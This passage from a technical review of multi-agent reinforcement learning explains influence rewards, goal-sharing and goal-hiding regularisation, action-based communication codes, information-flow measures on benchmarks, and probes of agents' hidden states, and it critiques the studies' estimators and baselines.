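Holding the situation fixed and changing only one agent's action removes the effect of a common cause such as the evader. The influence measure of Jaques and colleagues, which the previous section described for messages, was first defined for ordinary actions. It compares $p$, B's action probabilities given what A did, with $q$, the average of those probabilities over everything A might have done, holding B's view and hidden state fixed. The gap between them, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum p\log_2(p/q)$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

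Suppose A walks north 20% of the time and otherwise stands still. B goes north with probability 0.9 if A does and 0.1 if A stands still. On average, B goes north with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. When A walks, its influence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.26} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.74} \approx 1.32 \text{ bits},$$

and when A stands still, the same calculation gives about 0.12 bits. The rarer action has far more influence because it moves B further from its average behaviour. Weighted by how often A does each, the two figures average 0.36 bits, which is exactly the conditional mutual information between the two actions given the situation. Mutual information is symmetric, but the separate figures are effects of A on B.

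Jaques and colleagues added this quantity to an agent's ordinary reward. One of their test games was Cleanup, in which five agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. An agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In one run they gave the extra reward to a single agent, coloured purple. The others wandered about while they waited for apples to appear, but the purple agent moved only to go after an apple.

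The purple agent's movements came to indicate whether there were apples. At one moment of high influence, it set off towards an apple outside the yellow agent's field of view, and the yellow agent's action probabilities shifted. At another, an agent that had been cleaning the river could not see whether apples had grown. The purple agent could see the whole patch and turned away from it, and the cleaner's action probabilities shifted too. The researchers described the purple agent's behaviour as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and saw something similar in their second game, Harvest.

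The influence calculation is strong evidence that the yellow agent's policy responded to the purple agent's actions, because only those actions changed between the comparisons. The researchers interpret the recording as showing that the yellow agent took the movement as a sign of an apple. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by checking whether the yellow agent's hidden state encoded the apple's presence.

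This case is also closer to a dedicated message than it looks, because the agents received one another's actions as direct input to their networks, even when the acting agent was out of view. The influencing agent had to choose its action first so the others could respond within the same time step.

In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used these predictions to work out its own influence. It earned the extra reward only for influencing agents it could see, though the direct input remained. Both versions raised the total reward of the group:

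| Collective reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward, calculated from the other agents' networks | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward, calculated from learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

We can't attribute these gains to signalling alone, since an agent can influence others without informing them. In one test, Jaques and colleagues shut one agent in a box that another agent could open, and gave the agent outside unlimited apples. An agent trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, and its influence reward spiked when it did, while an agent with ordinary training never opened it. Opening the box influenced the trapped agent by letting it out, whether or not it also revealed anything. Blocking another agent's path can influence it in the same way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that influence need not be cooperative.

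### Training an agent to reveal or hide its goal

Counterfactual influence requires a second agent whose response can be measured or predicted. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) shaped an agent's signals with no observer present. The agent, Alice, knows which of several goals will be rewarded, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her.

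Let $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ be the probability that Alice takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Averaging over goals gives $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which is what an observer would expect without knowing the goal. The amount that Alice's actions reveal is the mutual information between action and goal given the state:

$$I_{\text{action}} = I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_g(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(a \mid s)]\,\big].$$

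Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the goals and states Alice meets. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice to maximise expected reward plus $\beta I_{\text{action}}$. A positive $\beta$ favours actions that reveal the goal, and a negative $\beta$ favours actions that conceal it.

They also tried a version for observers that can see where Alice is but not what Alice is doing, as when a robot's actions are forces at its joints. It uses the information in positions:

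$$I_{\text{state}} = I(S;G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s \mid g)}{p(s)}\right].$$

A square reveals a lot about Alice's goal if she visits it often under one goal and seldom under the others. This version is harder to optimise because it requires counting how often Alice visits each square under each goal.

The first test was a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row, so every shortest route to either goal has four steps up and two to the side, in any order. If she always moves sideways first, towards the goal, her first step reveals one full bit. If she always goes up first, she takes the same actions for both goals until she reaches the top row, so she reveals nothing before then. Training with positive and negative $\beta$ produced these two habits, respectively. Both versions of the information term gave similar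 results because each action in this grid leads to a definite square.

Alice's policy was then frozen, and Bob learned to find the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide the goal than when she had learned to share it. Only $\beta$ differed between the two versions of Alice, and their routes were equally short, so the delay very probably came from the information in Alice's moves. The figure compares the best of ten Bobs trained with each Alice, so it describes a capable observer. When Alice was trained without the information term, Bob's results were in between, but closer to those with the sharing Alice. Ordinary training had left much of the information about the goal in Alice's moves, even though nothing rewarded her for revealing it.

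Hiding her goal did not slow Alice down in that grid, but in a second game it did. Alice and Bob each had to fetch a key before entering the correct door, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could take a key that fitted only one door, which revealed her goal, or make a detour for a master key that opened both. When trained to share her goal, or trained with no information term, Alice always took the shortest path, and Bob arrived first or at the same time in nearly every episode. When trained to hide it, Alice made the detour from about half of the starting positions, and Bob won or tied in far fewer than half of the episodes.

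Mutual information sets a limit on what Bob can learn. If $I_{\text{action}}$ is zero, no observer can guess the goal from Alice's actions alone better than chance. A high value means only that the information is available, and Strouse and colleagues noted that Bob may fail to extract it if his network is simple. Training of this kind therefore ensures positive signalling but not positive listening, which depends on the observer.

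### Codes built from ordinary actions

Alice's signals were easy to interpret because going left suggests a goal on the left. An action can also serve as an arbitrary symbol if the agents share a code. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such codes from what they call scouting actions. These actions gather or reveal information, and they either have little effect on the task itself or have the same effect whichever one the agent picks. Hints in Hanabi are an example, because every hint uses up one token, whatever its content.

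One of their games, Guessing Numbers, shows how much the choice of a hint can convey. Each of three players has a digit that only the other two can see. On each turn, a player either guesses its own digit or reveals whether one of the seven segments in another player's digit, drawn as on a calculator display, is on or off. The segment's state gives at most one bit, but the choice among 14 possible hints, seven for each of the other two players, can carry up to $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits. Identifying a digit takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so with the right code, one hint can tell a player its entire digit, whether the revealed segment is on or off.

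In Wang and colleagues' method, an agent first decides whether to send information. If it does, one part of its policy selects a message, a fixed map turns the message into a scouting action, and the other agents reverse the map to recover the message. The researchers tried two ways of training the agents. In the first, they chose a random one-to-one map at the start, and the agents learned what to use each message for. In the second, the agents first learned to communicate over a direct channel, and the researchers then translated their messages into actions and trained the agents further.

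For games in which the agents see much of the same information, they added a trick from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. Suppose player A wants to tell B that B's digit is 3 and C that C's digit is 9. A adds the two digits to get 12, keeps the last digit, and gives hint number 2. B sees C's 9, calculates $2 - 9 = -7$, and adds 10 to get 3. C sees B's 3, calculates $2 - 3 = -1$, and adds 10 to get 9. B and C have learned different facts from the same public action. If B then uses a hint to tell A what A's digit is, all three can guess correctly, and the game ends in five turns.

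Agents that Wang and colleagues trained with a random map, without the hat trick, took 8.63 steps on average, compared with about 12.4 for standard agents with no such protocol. In Revealing Goals, four agents on a 5 × 5 grid look for targets that only their teammates can see, and can uncover neighbouring squares for everyone. The random-map agents scored 2.17 times as much as the standard ones in this task.

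The map adds no information, because a one-to-one map only renumbers the actions and the standard agents in Guessing Numbers could see the same hints. The improvement presumably came from how the agents learned. The decoded message reached the receiver as a separate input, and the receiver's errors passed back to the sender during training, much as they do with a dedicated channel.

In four-player Hanabi, the second training method combined with the hat trick scored 24.91 out of 25, compared with 23.81 for the best previous learning algorithm and 24.96 for a program that searches through possible moves. The 24.91 comes from the best of several training runs, so a typical run may score lower. The content of the hints still mattered. When Wang and colleagues shuffled which hint stood for which message and retrained only the agents' other actions, some of the shuffled versions did better than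 the original, apparently because their hints also revealed more useful cards.

Training shaped these agents' choice of hints for its effect on the other players, so the hints are not implicit signals in the sense of the pursuit experiments, even though the agents have no message channel. The researchers supplied the map from hints to messages, and only the meanings of the messages emerged from training. An observer who knows the map can tell which message an agent sent, but still has to find out what it means.

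The method also depends on agents having some actions they can use to signal without hurting their performance on the task. Wang and colleagues left environments without natural scouting actions to future work, since an agent there would have to choose actions that both carry a message and help with the task. The pursuit game is one such environment, because a slow pursuer that changes its heading to send a symbol may fall further behind the evader.

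## Measuring information flow from recorded observations and actions

Swapping messages or changing actions requires running the agents' networks, but Tessera and colleagues designed measures that need only a recording of what each agent observed and did. They wanted to know what benchmarks, the standard tasks for comparing training methods, require of agents. Many of these tasks are supposed to be hard because each agent sees only part of the situation and must act without knowing what the others have seen. A team with a high score may have overcome this difficulty or avoided it.

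*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which agents can score well without observing one another. At each step, four agents choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and correct guesses earn reward for the team. Each agent normally sees its two neighbours' previous actions. Agents with these observations and memory scored 9.97, but agents that observed nothing still scored about 9 because all four had settled into predictable habits. When fixed programs replaced two of the four agents, every version scored below 5.

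The researchers then trained new agents alongside fixed partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, but blind agents could not. The mutual information computed from recorded observations and actions was low in the original game and clearly higher in this one.

### What each measure holds fixed

The simplest measure in the 2026 suite is observation–action relevance, the mutual information between an agent's current observation $o_t$ and its action $a_t$:

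$$I(o_t; a_t).$$

It is high if the agent reacts to what it sees and low if the agent follows a routine regardless. A high value does not rule out memory, because what an agent sees now usually overlaps with what it saw before. History–action relevance therefore holds the current observation fixed:

$$I(h_t; a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is a record of the agent's past. This is positive when an agent acts differently in two moments that look the same to it, as a cook might if it saw the recipe some steps ago and now faces a shelf of ingredients.

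Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action once the conditioning variables are known. The result ranges from 0 to 1, where 0.1 means the added variable removes a tenth of that uncertainty.

An agent can depend on its history without benefiting from it, so the suite also includes a performance test. The researchers train recurrent agents, which have memory, and feed-forward agents, which act only on the current observation. They pair up runs with the same random seed and subtract the average rewards:

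$$\Delta_{\text{mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}}) - J(\pi_{\text{feed-forward}}).$$

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance. A task counts as benefiting from memory only if it passes this test and the recurrent agents' history–action relevance exceeds a chance baseline.

The other three measures involve two agents. Private information flow from A to B is

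$$I(\tau^A_{t-1}, o^A_t;\; a^B_t \mid \tau^B_{t-1}, o^B_t),$$

where $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything an agent observed and did up to the previous step. Tessera and colleagues take a positive value to mean that A has information relevant to B's action that is missing from B's own record.

As defined, however, this quantity is always zero for agents that act separately. B's network computes its action probabilities from B's own history and current observation. B's action is then sampled at random from those probabilities, so nothing A knows can improve the prediction. Any information from A that can affect B's action is already in B's record. As long as B's recorded observation includes everything its network receives, a positive estimate must come from an incomplete record of B's past or from estimation error.

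Action–action coupling measures how strongly the agents' actions at the same step are linked, given what both currently see:

$$I(a^A_t; a^B_t \mid o^A_t, o^B_t).$$

Neither agent can react to the other's simultaneous choice, so any remaining link between their choices must come from something they carry over from earlier steps. Feed-forward agents carry nothing over, so their true value is zero.

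Directed action information averages over the $T$ steps of an episode:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^A_{t-1}; a^B_t \mid \tau^B_{t-1}).$$

Here B's current observation is not held fixed, so new information can reach B through it. If A's last move changes what B sees now and B reacts, A's past predicts B's action better than B's own past does.

This measure is based on directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, show how it relates to ordinary mutual information. For two sequences $x$ and $y$ of length $n$,

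$$I(x^n;y^n) = \sum_t I(x^{t-1};y_t \mid y^{t-1}) + \sum_t I(y^{t-1};x_t \mid x^{t-1}) + \sum_t I(x_t;y_t \mid x^{t-1},y^{t-1}).$$

The three sums are the flow from $x$'s past to $y$, the flow from $y$'s past to $x$, and the coupling within each step. Massey's quantity adds the coupling to the flow in one direction, whereas Tessera and colleagues keep only the flow from the past. Their action–action coupling resembles the third sum, but it conditions on the current observations instead of the pasts, so the values in the suite do not add up to a total.

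### Coupled actions with no flow from the past

The doorway that fits only one agent shows how the last two measures can give different results. Suppose a light flashes green or red with equal probability and both agents see it. One step later the light is off and they act. If it was green, A goes and B waits. If it was red, B goes and A waits. Each meeting is a separate episode.

Both agents see a dark light whenever they act, so holding their current observations fixed does not change the action–action coupling. B goes half the time, and A's action predicts exactly when, so the coupling at that step is one bit.

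B's own past includes the flash, which already determines what B will do. A's past contains the same flash and adds no information, so the directed action information is zero from A to B and, likewise, from B to A. The light must be out for the coupling to be nonzero, because if it were still shining, the current observations would determine both actions.

Now suppose that only A sees the flash and acts on it, and B sees A's choice one step later and does the opposite. B's earlier past doesn't help predict its action, but A's past determines it, so directed action information is one bit at the step when B acts. The coupling is zero because B's current observation already shows A's choice.

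| Arrangement | Action–action coupling | Directed action information, A to B | Private information flow, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both saw the flash | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Only A saw it, and B watches A | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| A always goes first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Private information flow is zero even where A clearly informs B. When A always goes first, neither action is uncertain, and the scaled measures are undefined because they divide zero by zero. Tessera and colleagues warn that action–action coupling can indicate rigid conventions, but a completely rigid convention produces no such coupling. The measure detects roles that agents decide again in each episode.

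### What 37 benchmark tasks demanded

Tessera and colleagues trained agents on 37 tasks with two standard algorithms, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO. Both use a critic, an extra network that predicts future reward during training. Each agent has its own critic in independent PPO, while the critic in multi-agent PPO can use information from the whole team. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents ten times each, without sharing weights between agents. They counted a task as showing one of the two-agent properties if any agent's estimate exceeded its chance baseline under any training configuration.

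| Benchmark | Benefit from memory | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, older maps | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original *Overcooked* | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| *OvercookedV2* | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
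| **All** | **16 of 37 (43%)** | **26 (70%)** | **24 (65%)** | **30 (81%)** |

(SMAX is a simplified version of battles in the game *StarCraft*, and MaBrax divides the body of a simulated robot among several agents.)

History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 tasks, but memory raised rewards in only 16. The researchers concluded that the current observation is often enough for a high score. In the kitchen tasks, though, the results may reflect training more than the task itself. Recurrent agents did worse than feed-forward ones by a median of 220 points in one original layout and about 61 points in one of the newer ones. A recurrent network can in principle learn to ignore its memory and do just as well, so these agents were probably harder to train. A better-trained agent might still benefit from memory in a kitchen with a hidden recipe.

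The particle worlds, in which agents are dots moving on a plane, were the only benchmark where every task met all the criteria. In the speaker–listener task, the speaker sees which landmark is the goal but can't move, so it sends three-component messages to the listener, which can move but has no other way to learn the goal. Memory raised the score by 14.84 points. Directed action information exceeded 0.15, the highest of the three tasks, as expected when one agent depends on the other for the goal.

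In the reference task, both agents move, and each sees the other's goal and can send ten-component messages. Memory added 6.50 points. History–action relevance was only about 0.06, and directed action information was also low. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to goal information being available at every step. This explanation seems incomplete, since the listener in the other task also receives a message at every step.

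In the spread task, agents cannot send messages and must each cover a different landmark. Memory added only 2.50 points, even though history–action relevance and private information flow were the highest of the three tasks. Directed action information was about 0.12. The tasks are scored differently, so their gains can't be ranked, but agents can evidently depend strongly on history without gaining much from memory.

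The researchers also checked their measure of observation–action relevance by adding random noise to the observations of feed-forward agents, up to half of each input's normal variation. Scores fell further in the spread task than in the reference task, which fits the higher relevance measured in agents trained on the spread task.

In the kitchens, the share of tasks with private information flow rose from 20% in the original version to 82% in *OvercookedV2*. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works, because the designers of the newer version hid information from some cooks. But if the true value is zero in both versions, the estimates must reflect something else, perhaps that a partner's record helps an imperfect predictor more when the partner has seen the recipe. The share of tasks with directed action information, whose true value can be positive, rose from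 40% to 100%, which is better evidence of the same change.

In two-player Hanabi, memory added 0.28 points out of a possible 25, which was not statistically significant. Tessera and colleagues (2025) noted that the agents could see the whole discard pile, and therefore much of the game's history, at every turn. Agents that saw only the top card might need to remember more. Private information flow did not exceed its baseline, even though each player sees the other's cards and the game depends on hints about them. The hints arrive in the receiver's own observations, which the measure holds fixed. Players also take turns, so little coupling could appear within a step.

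Same-step coupling was common on these benchmarks, but the counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that coordination frequently relies on this brittle coupling instead of influence over time. Ten tasks showed directed action information without action–action coupling, while only four showed the reverse, three of them in the original kitchens. The measured coupling was also tiny, mostly between 0.00 and 0.03. In the original kitchens it was 0.01 or 0.02, and feed-forward cooks, whose true value is zero, scored at least as high as recurrent ones, so the apparent coupling is probably an estimation error, at least in those kitchens.

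### Estimating from samples

At the doorway we could simply count how often each combination occurs. Observations in most benchmarks consist of many numbers and two moments are rarely identical, so the suite compares similar moments instead. PyPI's *dec pomdp diagnostics*, the page for the researchers' software, gives the settings. For tasks with separate actions to choose from, the conditional measures work roughly as follows:

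1. For one recorded moment, find the 25 moments most similar to it in the variables held fixed, and note how often B took each action.
2. Find the 25 most similar moments when the comparison also includes A's record, and note the frequencies again.
3. Measure the gap between the two sets of frequencies, and average it over many moments.

Measuring observation–action relevance requires no conditioning. For low-dimensional observations, the software uses a method from *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* that measures how tightly observations leading to the same action cluster together.

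Frequencies estimated from 25 moments are noisy, so the two sets differ even if A's record is irrelevant. In the software page's example of 1,200 steps of random observations and actions, the estimates were 0.043 for history–action relevance and 0.037 for directed action information, though the true value of both is zero.

To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within each episode, recompute the measures, and accept a result only if it exceeds the average for the shuffled data. Noise alone would pass that test about half the time, and more often when the highest value is taken over several agents and configurations. The procedure, which the researchers call conservative, is cautious only about declaring a property absent. By default, the software also requires the result to exceed the shuffled average by a margin of 0.01.

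A more serious problem is that shuffling breaks every link, including the one between an agent's action and its own observation. The baseline therefore represents agents that act at random, but it should represent agents that react only to what they see. If the 25 "similar" moments are only roughly similar, any extra variable that helps identify B's situation will also help predict B's action, which makes the estimate positive in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

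The feed-forward agents have no memory, so their true history–action relevance is zero. But their estimated relevance ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 in the original kitchens, and was 0.46 for one simulated robot. Errors this large cast doubt on the finding that policies depend on history in all 37 tasks, though they don't affect the comparison of rewards.

Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, proposed a better baseline that shuffles values only among moments when the variables held fixed are similar. B's action would then be swapped only with actions B took in similar situations, which preserves most of the link between B's action and B's own observation.

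This still requires enough similar moments. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour tests typically need larger samples than other tests and become more variable with more conditioning variables. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that nearest-neighbour methods are hard to beat with small samples and few dimensions but fail on raw high-dimensional data. The hidden states in the audit had 64 or 128 numbers, and the software uses at most 8,000 moments per agent by default. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) recommends checking an estimate by repeating the calculation on smaller subsamples. An estimate that drifts as the sample shrinks is probably biased.

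Results for Hanabi suggest that the estimates can be unstable. In 2025 the group estimated the mutual information between observations and actions at 69% of its theoretical maximum. In 2026 it estimated the mutual information at 10% to 14% of the actions' uncertainty. That uncertainty can't exceed the theoretical maximum, so dividing by it should have raised the percentage. The agents were newly trained, but the estimation method probably explains most of such a large drop.

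The measurement also depends on how an agent's past is recorded. For feed-forward agents, the suite uses the last three steps. For recurrent agents, it uses the hidden state, which contains only what the network retained. Suppose two cooks, A and B, both see a soup start cooking, but only A's hidden state keeps track of the time. When B next looks at the pot, the soup is ready and B fetches a dish. B's full history would have predicted this action as well as A's, but B's hidden state does not, so A appears to have informed B.

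The measure also misses a real influence if A's network has discarded a fact about its own past that B reacts to. A hidden state may also encode the current observation in a form closer to the final action than the raw observation is, and the estimator can wrongly count this as memory. Because the two kinds of agent have different records, their values on these measures aren't directly comparable.

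### Prediction and influence

Even a perfect estimate would not show that one agent influenced the other. Tessera and colleagues describe directed action information above its baseline as "genuine causal influence from past actions", although they also warn that the measures do not establish cause.

Suppose A sees the flash at the doorway one step before B, and B acts as soon as it sees the flash. A's past contains the colour and B's past does not, so the directed action information from A to B is one bit, even though B would have done the same without A. Conditioning on the colour would remove the bit, but researchers can do this only if they recorded the colour.

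One variable can also influence another without improving predictions of it. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied rows of cells that repeatedly update their states according to their neighbours. They compared a causal measure with transfer entropy, which, like directed action information, measures how much one variable's past adds to predictions of another. In regions with a repeating pattern, changing a cell would have changed its neighbour, but each cell's own past already predicted what it would do, so transfer entropy was close to zero. Averaged over the whole system, the causal measure was 0.52 bits and transfer entropy was 0.08 bits.

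Directed action information could also be zero between two cooks circling the ring-shaped kitchen in step, even though each might stop if the other did. If neither ever stops, each cook's own past moves are enough to predict their next one.

Pairwise measures can also miss influence in larger teams. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, give an example that carries over directly to agents. A and B each move left or right at random, and at the next step C goes forward only if they moved the same way. Neither move alone helps predict C's action, so both directed measures are zero, even though the two moves together determine it completely, an effect called synergy. The paper also shows that the measures can attribute to one source what two sources determine jointly, because holding a variable fixed does not subtract its influence. It notes that directed information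 has the same flaw.

Researchers can settle the doorway case by changing A's action and observing B's response, as in the calculation of counterfactual influence. They can't do this with a recording alone, but those who trained the agents usually still have the networks and can run this test.

The measures also do not identify what the information is about. Mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, so renaming the values does not change it. The directed action information between the speaker and listener could be the same whether the speaker's messages named a landmark or gave a direction to move.

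## Reading a teammate's goal from an agent's hidden state

Researchers use probes to find out whether an agent's network contains a fact about a teammate, such as where the teammate is heading. A probe is a simple model trained to predict that fact from the agent's hidden state. The method became popular in research on language models, where the fact is usually a linguistic property (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

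### Building a probe

Take the spread task from the particle worlds, with three agents and three landmarks to cover. To test whether agent A's network encodes B's destination, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the trained agents, run several thousand episodes, and record A's hidden state $h$ at every step.
2. Label each recorded state with the landmark where B finished that episode.
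3. Set aside some whole episodes for testing. Neighbouring steps of an episode look much alike, so if they fell on both sides of the split, a probe could score well just by recognising the episode.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the remaining episodes. It gives each landmark $k$ a score $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a constant, and picks the landmark with the highest score.
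5. Measure its accuracy on the test episodes, and compare this with guessing and with the same kind of probe trained on A's raw observation.

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one could compute B's destination itself from any record of positions. We would then learn little about A's network from the classifier's success.

### The agent that always went to the same place

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether a teammate's goal could be read from an agent's hidden state. Each agent observed 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more and fitted a separate probe for each of the 25 steps in an episode.

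The first probes did suspiciously well. Training had given the agents favourite landmarks, as these figures from one training run show. They cover the 48% of episodes in which each agent covered a different landmark:

| Where the agent finished | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landmark 1** | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| **Landmark 2** | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| **Landmark 3** | 1% | 0% | 99% |

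The team had learned a convention that made agent 3's landmark nearly constant, so a probe that ignored its input and always predicted "landmark 3" would be right about agent 3 in 99% of these episodes. With so little variation to decode, high accuracy would not show that the other agents' networks contain any information about agent 3.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a study of single agents, corrects for this with a score called recovery:

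$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}.$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The constant guess about agent 3 has a recovery of zero.

Matiisen and colleagues removed the habit by training new agents and shuffling their order at the start of every episode. The order determines which slot in an agent's observation holds each teammate's data, so an agent could no longer assume that the teammate in a given slot would go to a given landmark.

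They also tested how well agents adjusted to partners with fixed goals. They paired one trained agent with two simple programs, called "Sheldon" agents, that each went straight to their own landmark, leaving one free. The three covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free landmark was agent 3's favourite, but in only 5% when it was landmark 1 and 2% when it was landmark 2.

The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), gives averages over five training runs:

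| Episodes with all landmarks covered | With co-trained partners | With fixed-goal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |

An agent that ignores its partners can score at most about a third in the right-hand column, because it chooses a landmark regardless of which is free. (Landmarks that nearly overlap make this limit slightly inexact.) The ordinary agents averaged below the limit. The shuffled agents scored 40%, which is not far above the limit, but they must have responded to their partners at least some of the time to exceed it.

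### What the hidden layer adds

In the shuffled agents, probes on the first hidden layer predicted a teammate's final landmark with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. This is a recovery of roughly 0.25 to 0.55 on Allchin's scale. The journal version reports 55% to 80% accuracy, rising as the episode goes on. Probes on the second layer did worse, and probes on the raw observation were close to chance.

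It may seem odd that the observation did so badly, since the network computes its hidden layers from the observation and cannot add any information. But the observation holds the answer in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Suppose a teammate on a line always goes to the nearer of two landmarks:

| Teammate's position | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Teammate goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
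| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs in each column add up to zero over the first two rows, and also over the last two. Any linear score therefore has the same total over both pairs of rows, so it cannot be positive for both rows of the first pair and negative for both rows of the second. A hidden layer can separate the pairs because its units output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. The outputs of two such units can add up to the teammate's distance from landmark 1, and those of two more to its distance from landmark 2. The difference between these distances gives the answer and is a weighted sum of the four units' outputs.

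Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned a transformation that makes their teammates' intentions explicit. They may be right, but an untrained layer of 128 units also computes many non-linear combinations of the positions, and some of these would help a probe. Neither version of the study reports running the same probe on an untrained network, which would show how much of the accuracy is possible without training.

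The probe's accuracy may also come from the agent's own destination, which probes read more easily than its teammates'. Because the agents try to cover different landmarks, knowing that A is going to landmark 1 leaves two candidates for B, and a guess between them is right half the time. A probe may therefore reach 50% accuracy without any information about B, and measured from that baseline, 70% is a recovery of only 0.4. The raw-observation probe doesn't rule this out, because A's own destination may be just as hard to read from the observation. A better control would train and test the probe only on episodes in which A finished at the same landmark, much as conditional mutual information holds a third variable fixed.

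The word "intentions" may also overstate what the hidden state encodes. Accuracy was above chance at the first step, before the teammates had moved, possibly because the probe could predict that each teammate would go to the nearest landmark. It stayed below 100% even at the last step, when the teammates had reached their final positions. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that an agent only needs to predict whether its own landmark will be free, not which teammate will go where. If so, the probe was trained to predict something slightly different from what the network needed to compute.

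### Game facts in Capture the Flag

In the same year, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) published a much larger study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents that saw only the pixels on their screens to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently, and asked each about five moments in the past, present and future. They fitted a linear probe for each of the resulting 200 facts on 4.5 million game situations and tested the probes on separate episodes.

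Each probe's score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%, however rare the "yes" cases are. Probes for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the best agents and 70% on a simpler baseline agent. The comparisons also included an untrained network. During training, facts about the flags became readable before facts about the teammate's situation.

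One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. The researchers counted a unit as selective for a fact if a simple threshold on the unit's activity classified that fact with more than 97% accuracy. This is a weaker test for rare facts, since always answering "no" would be 90% accurate for a fact that is true a tenth of the time. It is also unclear where the information came from, because players could see the status of the flags on the screen. The agent may have read the display and inferred nothing from its teammate's behaviour.

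### Partners' abilities

Later studies probed for lasting traits of a partner, such as the training stage that Zhang and colleagues read from their cook's hidden state. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained cooks with partners that worked at different speeds on two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The main cook could not see these speeds directly, but it could assign its partner to either job. The researchers averaged the main cook's hidden states from the start of the episode up to a given moment and trained probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from this average.

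At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the cook watched its partner work. Accuracy was highest for cooks that had trained with varied partners and could assign them jobs. It was much lower for cooks that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs, and lower even than for cooks that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues concluded that agents model their partners when doing so helps them make decisions.

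Training with a single partner didn't require cooks to learn how partners differ, yet probes could read partners' speeds from these cooks' hidden states too. A fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen, and a recurrent network will carry some trace of that even if training gave it no use for the information. Random numbers are therefore too weak a baseline, and a probe on averaged raw observations would have been more informative. The comparison between the groups of cooks is better evidence, but a cook that assigns jobs according to speed must represent its own choice of job, and a probe could read the partner's speed from that choice.

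In another experiment, the researchers switched the cook's partner halfway through the episode, replacing one that was faster at preparing ingredients with one that was faster at serving. The cook's hidden states moved towards those from episodes with the second type of partner, and the cook assigned its new partner mostly to serving. The cook received no signal that its partner had changed, so it must have detected the change from events in the kitchen.

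### A partner's corridor

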